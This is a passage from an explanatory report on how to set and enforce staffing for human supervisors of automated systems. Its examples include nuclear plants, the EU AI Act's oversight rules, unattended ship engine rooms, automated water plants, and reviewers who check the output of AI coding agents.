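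The reactors' design matters at least as much here as the crews' performance. The reactors are meant to shut down and cool themselves without power or human help, and NuScale's safety analysis does not rely on operator action in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. If that is right, too small a crew would be more likely to cause lost output or a messy recovery than a release of radiation. ONR warns its inspectors that modern displays and plant designs do not necessarily reduce staffing needs, and it expects engineering evidence for any extra time a passive safety system is supposed to provide.

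The trials have the same weakness as the Halden experiments, because crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. The trials also could not draw on operating experience, because nobody had built such a plant. An earthquake or a software fault could affect all 12 reactors at once, so the result depends heavily on whether the test scenarios included enough shared failures.

The NRC now has an optional set of rules for new designs, called Part 53, which does not use the table. An applicant proposes a staffing plan and supports it with an analysis of what people at that plant will have to do. NuScale had to get special approval for its crew, but under Part 53 applicants normally justify their staffing this way.

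### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits. Article 14 deals mainly with design. The company that develops the system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively, in proportion to the risks and to how independently the system acts. Overseers must be able to:

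- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs of trouble
- remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its results correctly
- ignore or reverse a result, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

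These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, move the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

Neither article sets a number of overseers or a limit on how much each may supervise. The Act's closest rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule doesn't limit how many matches each person checks, so two people could still have far too many.

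If an employer assigns one well-trained person to review 10,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift, that person has less than three seconds for each. The person may have the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, but the oversight could hardly be effective. The words "effectively" and "support" give a regulator grounds to object, but the regulator would have to argue from the facts of the case. Gaube and colleagues' warning about an illusion of control applies to lack of time as well as lack of power.

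### A fixed number or a case for each site

A fixed minimum is easy to enforce. An inspector can count the people in a control room without understanding the plant's safety analysis, and a manager under pressure to save money cannot argue the number down. But the number may be suited to an older technology, as it was for NuScale, or leave out people whose help the crew needs. It is also a poor measure of how busy those people are. The control tower in Washington had enough staff on the night of the 2025 collision, but one controller was doing two jobs.

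Proof for each site can reflect the equipment, the layout and the other work that people do, and it can justify a larger crew than a general rule would require. But the company that wants the cut usually produces the proof, choosing the scenarios and estimating the times, so the regulator needs enough expert staff to challenge those choices and estimates. The proof can also go out of date while the reduced crew stays in place.

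The two approaches work best in sequence. The company first proves how many people its site needs, and that number becomes a fixed minimum that anyone can check. Britain's nuclear sites do this with their minimum staff complement, and so did the closing site with the emergency hoses. The company would have to repeat the proof before lowering the number.

The company also has to watch for posts that become vacant without anyone deciding to cut them. Wright and King give an example of a site with 200 safety-critical posts, where the share filled fell from 93% at the start of the period to 85% in July. That is a loss of 16 people, as large as many planned reductions. If they resigned or retired, there might have been no proposal to assess, so the company needs to set in advance how many vacancies will trigger a review.

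## Redesigning a system for fewer supervisors

Many cargo ships sail through the night with nobody in the engine room. The engineers sleep in their cabins, and an alarm wakes them if something goes wrong. In most of the staff cuts described so far, a company removed people from a system designed to have more of them. A shipowner, by contrast, has to install the equipment that replaces the engineers, and satisfy the authorities that it works, before they may leave the engine room unattended.

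### Engine rooms with nobody in them

IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) called for extra protection against fire and flooding because automation was spreading. International requirements took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984).

IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004) requires a cargo ship with an empty engine room to be as safe as one with people there, in all sailing conditions. National authorities decide whether to allow passenger ships to run with an empty engine room. Most of the more detailed rules replace something that an engineer on watch would have done.

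| What an engineer on watch would do | What the ship needs instead |
| --- | --- |
| Spot a fire | Early detection in the boiler and engine air passages, and oil-mist or bearing-temperature monitors on large engines |
| See water collecting | Sensors in the bilge wells, which must be large enough to hold normal drainage for the whole unattended period |
| Carry out orders from the bridge | Full control of the propeller from the bridge, with a separate emergency stop |
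| Notice a fault | An alarm that sounds in the control room, the engineers' public rooms and at least one engineer's cabin |
| Stop failing machinery | Automatic shutdown of the affected part if the danger is immediate |
| Start another generator | A standby generator that starts and connects itself |

An automatic pump can hide a leak by keeping up with it, a problem Bainbridge described. The ship therefore needs a warning if the pump runs more often than expected or cannot keep up. If the alarm system loses its normal power supply, it must switch to a standby supply and raise an alarm about the loss. This guards against one kind of silent alarm failure, though it would not catch a frozen program like FirstEnergy's. Accepting one alarm must not block another, and each warning light must stay on until someone corrects the fault. If nobody attends to an alarm within a limited time, the system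 sounds a general call to the engineers.

The main engine is an exception to the rule about shutdowns, because a ship without propulsion drifts. It may stop automatically only if continuing to run could cause serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion. If the remote controls fail, the propeller normally keeps its last speed and direction until someone takes over at the engine.

The US Coast Guard's rules, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), apply the same test of equal safety and add ways to enforce it. Whether the Coast Guard accepts a smaller crew depends on how reliable the equipment is during a trial period and afterwards. If the equipment proves unsafe or unreliable, the owner must repair or replace it, or the Coast Guard changes the crew requirement. Before leaving the engine room, the crew must log a checklist confirming that they have done the daily maintenance,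 minimised fire and flooding hazards, and left the machinery fit to run unattended. The controls for flood valves must allow enough time for flooding to be detected, the crew to respond and the valve to operate, much as in the analysis of a credited response.

The safety record is less well documented than the rules. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Engine Room Fire* describes a container ship off Africa whose second engineer made his usual patrol at 10 p.m. and went to bed. An alarm woke him three hours later, and the fire alarm sounded before he had left his cabin. The first alarm reached the right person, but the fire had started before he could act.

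ATSB (2023), the Australian transport investigator, examined a 2021 fire on the ship MPV Everest, where fuel overflowed undetected and ignited. Poor engineering watchkeeping and features of the ship's automation had made the tank alarms less effective. The crew had also held too few engine room fire drills to know whether they were ready for a fire. These problems could affect any engine room that relies on alarms, whether or not it is meant to be staffed.

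Two fires cannot show whether unattended engine rooms are more or less dangerous than staffed ones. That would require fire and flooding rates for both, on ships of similar age and type. Ships have run with unattended engine rooms under international rules for more than 40 years, which suggests that regulators find the risk tolerable but does not prove that the ships are as safe as the rules require.

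### Water plants that run without operators

Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), drawn up by ten American states and Ontario, calls for full-time operators at plants treating river or lake water unless the regulator has approved an automation plan. Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* lists a 2022 edition as current, so a designer would need to check the newer wording. The 2012 conditions include:

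- automatic shutdown on every major alarm, with no automatic restart
- a certified operator on standby at all times, able to control the plant remotely and reach it within a reasonable time
- a visit by a certified operator at least once a day, and weekly checks of the communication and control systems
- enough treated water in storage to supply customers and keep disinfection working while the plant is stopped
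- a demonstration period of six months or more, with a certified operator on duty and deliberate tests of each critical component

Unlike a ship, which keeps going when its controls fail, a water plant stops when it has a major alarm, because the town can use stored water for a while. Restarting the plant is riskier than stopping it, because a plant that restarted before anyone had found the fault could send badly treated water to customers.

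Rules in individual states are similar. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* allows automatic shutdown if a person restarts the plant. Plants that treat only groundwater, in processes not exposed to contamination, may start automatically. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires an operations manual that identifies a primary and a secondary responder to alarms. A State of Oregon checklist begins with whether operators are on site whenever the plant is running and, if not, which alarms are in place.

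An automatic shutdown can fail, as it did at the Rosebery treatment works in Scotland on 27 November 2021, when water flowed through for four hours without treatment or disinfection. According to DWQR, Scotland's drinking water regulator, the main controller was overloaded and wrongly configured, and it overrode the separate controller that should have closed the inlet valves when the main one failed. Staff at the control centre missed the first alarm among the many that arrived during a storm. A standby operator eventually went to the works, reset the controller and restored treatment, but tests found the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in the treated water. The same fault let untreated water through again on 14 December, for about three and a half hours.

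Scottish Water could probably have found the configuration error by switching off the main controller in a test and seeing whether the valves closed. The regulator also wants companies to check a controller's capacity before connecting new signals to it. That check matters in a redesign because replacing people usually means adding sensors and alarms.

As with ships, one incident cannot show how often unattended plants fail compared with staffed ones. The argument for these rules is therefore mostly based on engineering, supported by the failures that each condition would have made less likely.

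### Requirements that an engineer can check

The ship and water rules, together with the earlier accidents, suggest five requirements for a system that will have fewer supervisors.

| Requirement | A check that it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Record the staffing that the design assumes | Pick any critical alarm. The file should name the post that responds, where that person will be, their other duties and the time allowed |
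| Treat that staffing as an operating limit | Sign out one person too many. The system should slow, shrink or stop without waiting for a manager to decide |
| Size the help for the worst shared event | Simulate the event on every machine it could affect. The last machine in the queue should get help in time |
| Test the system with nobody answering | Have staff watch without responding. The system should reach a safe state and stay there for the longest possible absence plus the time needed to recover |
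| Give the remaining staff the information and practice to take over | Call out the least experienced person at night, without warning. They should diagnose the fault and take control in time |

Plants have operating limits for temperature and pressure, and many shut down automatically if they exceed one. Few enforce a minimum number of people on duty this way. At Texas City, BP's reviewers wanted a second board operator for start-ups, but nothing stopped the crew from starting without one. If the feed valve had stayed closed until two operators logged in, the recommendation would have been much harder to ignore.

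For a fleet of vehicles, the limit can come from the worst event that many of them would share:

largest fleet = helpers on duty × longest acceptable wait ÷ (share of vehicles stopped × minutes per request)

Suppose ten helpers are on duty, each request takes one minute, and a power cut could stop a quarter of the fleet at once. If the last vehicle must be moving again within five minutes, the company can run 10 × 5 ÷ (0.25 × 1) = 200 vehicles. If two helpers go home ill, the limit falls to 160. The software should then stop offering new rides and bring 40 vehicles back as they finish their trips, since stopping them in the road would cause the problem the limit is meant to prevent.

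A staffing limit also gives people a reason to cheat. The log on the BBC Marmara recorded a lookout who was not there, and a tired crew could just as easily borrow a colleague's login. The count should therefore include only people who answer test requests during the shift, and someone should occasionally check it in person.

The system has to be tested with no human responding, including when the equipment that performs the fallback fails. The test can still be safe if an experienced person is present with authority to end it. Testing this way is uncomfortable, which makes it tempting to rely on the specification instead, as TRW did with the Lewis satellite.

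Whether people have time to take over depends partly on the system's design. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people can take ten minutes to notice, understand and respond correctly in a crisis. This is a rough guide based on accident reviews and discussions with experts, and some people will need longer. Johnsen and Park recommend analysing each safety-critical task before designing the screens, so that people can see the state of the system at a glance. But if an alarm leaves only three minutes, the designer should assume the machine will have to act first.

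### A water plant without a night shift

A hypothetical plant treats river water for a town that uses 200 cubic metres an hour. One operator is always on duty. The owner wants to staff the plant only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and let it run by itself at night, so the first step is to list what the night operator does, including tasks that aren't in the job description.

| What the night operator does | Replacement | What could still go wrong |
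| --- | --- | --- |
| Watches the readings for cloudiness and chlorine | Continuous meters, including two for chlorine that raise an alarm if they disagree | Both chlorine meters may draw from the same blocked pipe |
| Adjusts the chemicals when rain muddies the river | Automatic dosing within a tested range, and shutdown outside it | A wet month may cause repeated shutdowns |
| Stops the plant if treatment fails | Automatic shutdown, with inlet valves that close if their controller fails | A wrong setting may hold the valves open |
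| Finds the fault and restarts the plant | A standby operator who can arrive within an hour, with stored water to cover the gap | The storm that stops the plant may also flood the road |
| Notices leaks, odd noises and the smell of chlorine | Flood, vibration and gas sensors, and an inspection before the day shift leaves | A fault that no sensor covers may go unnoticed until morning |
| Answers the phone and deals with intruders | Intruder alarms and a regional control centre that takes calls | The centre may be busy with other plants |
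| Refills chemicals and calibrates meters | The day shift does both, and keeps two days' stock in the feed tanks | The day shift may not have time |
| Tells the next shift what happened | An automatic summary of alarms and dose changes, which the day operator signs | The operator may sign it without reading it |

The amount of stored water determines how long the plant can be stopped before someone must restart it. Suppose the tank holds 2,200 cubic metres when full, but 400 must stay in it so that the chlorine has time to work before the water leaves. The other 1,800 cubic metres will last nine hours. If the standby operator arrives within an hour and needs two more to find the fault and restart the plant, the town uses 600 cubic metres and its supply is not interrupted.

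If the plant stops just after 7 p.m. and nobody answers the alarm, the day shift finds it 12 hours later and restarts it at 9 a.m. The town would need 2,800 cubic metres by then, but the tank reaches its reserve after nine hours, at 4 a.m. The owner could add 1,000 cubic metres of storage. It would be cheaper for someone at the regional control centre to check the plant at midnight and send an operator if it has stopped, which would have it running again by 3 a.m. A plant that stopped just after the midnight check would restart at 9 a.m., exactly when the tank reached its reserve, so a second check at 3 a.m. would be wise.

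At 7 p.m. the control system should allow the plant to run unattended only if four things are true: the standby operator has confirmed they are available, the tank is full, the river is no muddier than the dosing system can handle, and the day operator has completed the checklist. If any of these is false, the day operator stays until a replacement arrives, or the plant shuts down for the night. With only 1,400 cubic metres in the tank, for example, the usable water would last five hours instead of nine. If the river is too muddy, running the plant more slowly may be enough, provided the owner has tested this.

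The owner then runs the new system for at least six months while the night operators stay on to watch, stepping in only when necessary. Each intervention goes on the list of functions to replace. A full year would be better, because six months could miss the season when the river is muddiest. If the operators are still stepping in at the end, the plant is not ready to run without them.

### Designing the work of overseeing AI

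The same requirements can apply to people who check an AI system's output. A software team might limit the changes waiting for review to four hours of work per reviewer. If each change takes half an hour to review, two reviewers could have 16 changes waiting, and the coding agents would pause when they reached that number. If one reviewer went on holiday, the limit would drop to eight. The agents would produce less that week, and the manager would see the effect of the missing reviewer immediately.

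Recent research has looked more at what each overseer needs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Participants then designed, on paper, the screen they would have liked.

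The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI had reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and consult colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve design considerations. They also cite Sterz and others' four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when intervention is necessary, control over one's own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly.

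A staff cut can undermine all four even if the screen stays the same. With twice as many cases, an overseer has less time to understand each one, gets tired sooner and may stop caring. There may also be no colleague left to consult. The workshops are a good source of ideas, but they did not measure whether the new designs helped people catch more errors. A company could find out by planting known mistakes in the work and counting how many its overseers catch at the present workload and then at the proposed one.

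### Removing the human role entirely

Some engineers would object that these measures keep the least reliable part of the system, its human supervisors. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Johnsen and Park follow a standard ranking of safety measures that puts eliminating the hazard first and places procedures and training near the bottom. Some responses must also happen faster than people can act. On ships with oil-fired main boilers, the Coast Guard requires the fuel valves to close within four seconds after the automatic system detects an unsafe condition.

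The objection is right about many individual tasks, especially shutdowns where stopping is safe and a sensor can reliably detect the danger. Removing people from the whole system is much harder, because somebody still has to repair the sensors, restart the plant and deal with faults that the designers did not expect. At Rosebery the automatic protection was itself faulty, and a person had to restore treatment. Illinois sensibly allows automatic restarts only where the water is not exposed to contamination. A designer who claims that a system needs no supervisor should be able to show that after any fault, including a failure of the automatic protection, the system either recovers by itself or can wait safely until someone comes.

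### When redesign costs more than it saves

A redesign can easily cost more than it saves in staffing. Halving the hours of cover at the hypothetical water plant removes 84 a week, or two and a half posts at 33.6 hours each. If each post costs $80,000 a year, the saving is $200,000 a year. Suppose standby pay and extra maintenance take $80,000 of that, and the new equipment and testing cost $900,000. The owner would need seven and a half years to recover the $900,000, and might have to replace some of the electronics by then.

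Johnsen and Park answer complaints about the cost of designing for people by pointing to Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX, where poor safety cost far more. Those examples are weak evidence about an ordinary plant, because few plants will ever have an accident on that scale. A fairer estimate of the benefit is the cost of an accident multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If redesign lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million accident by one in a thousand, compared with cutting the night shift and changing nothing else, it is worth $50,000 a year. That would help pay for an expensive redesign but would not cover it alone.

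If the redesign would cost more than it saves, the owner can keep the night operators. Cutting them without the redesign looks cheaper only because the calculation leaves out the work they do. Some of the new equipment may be worth buying even if the operators stay. For example, an inlet valve that closes when treatment fails also protects the town when the operator is in the next room.
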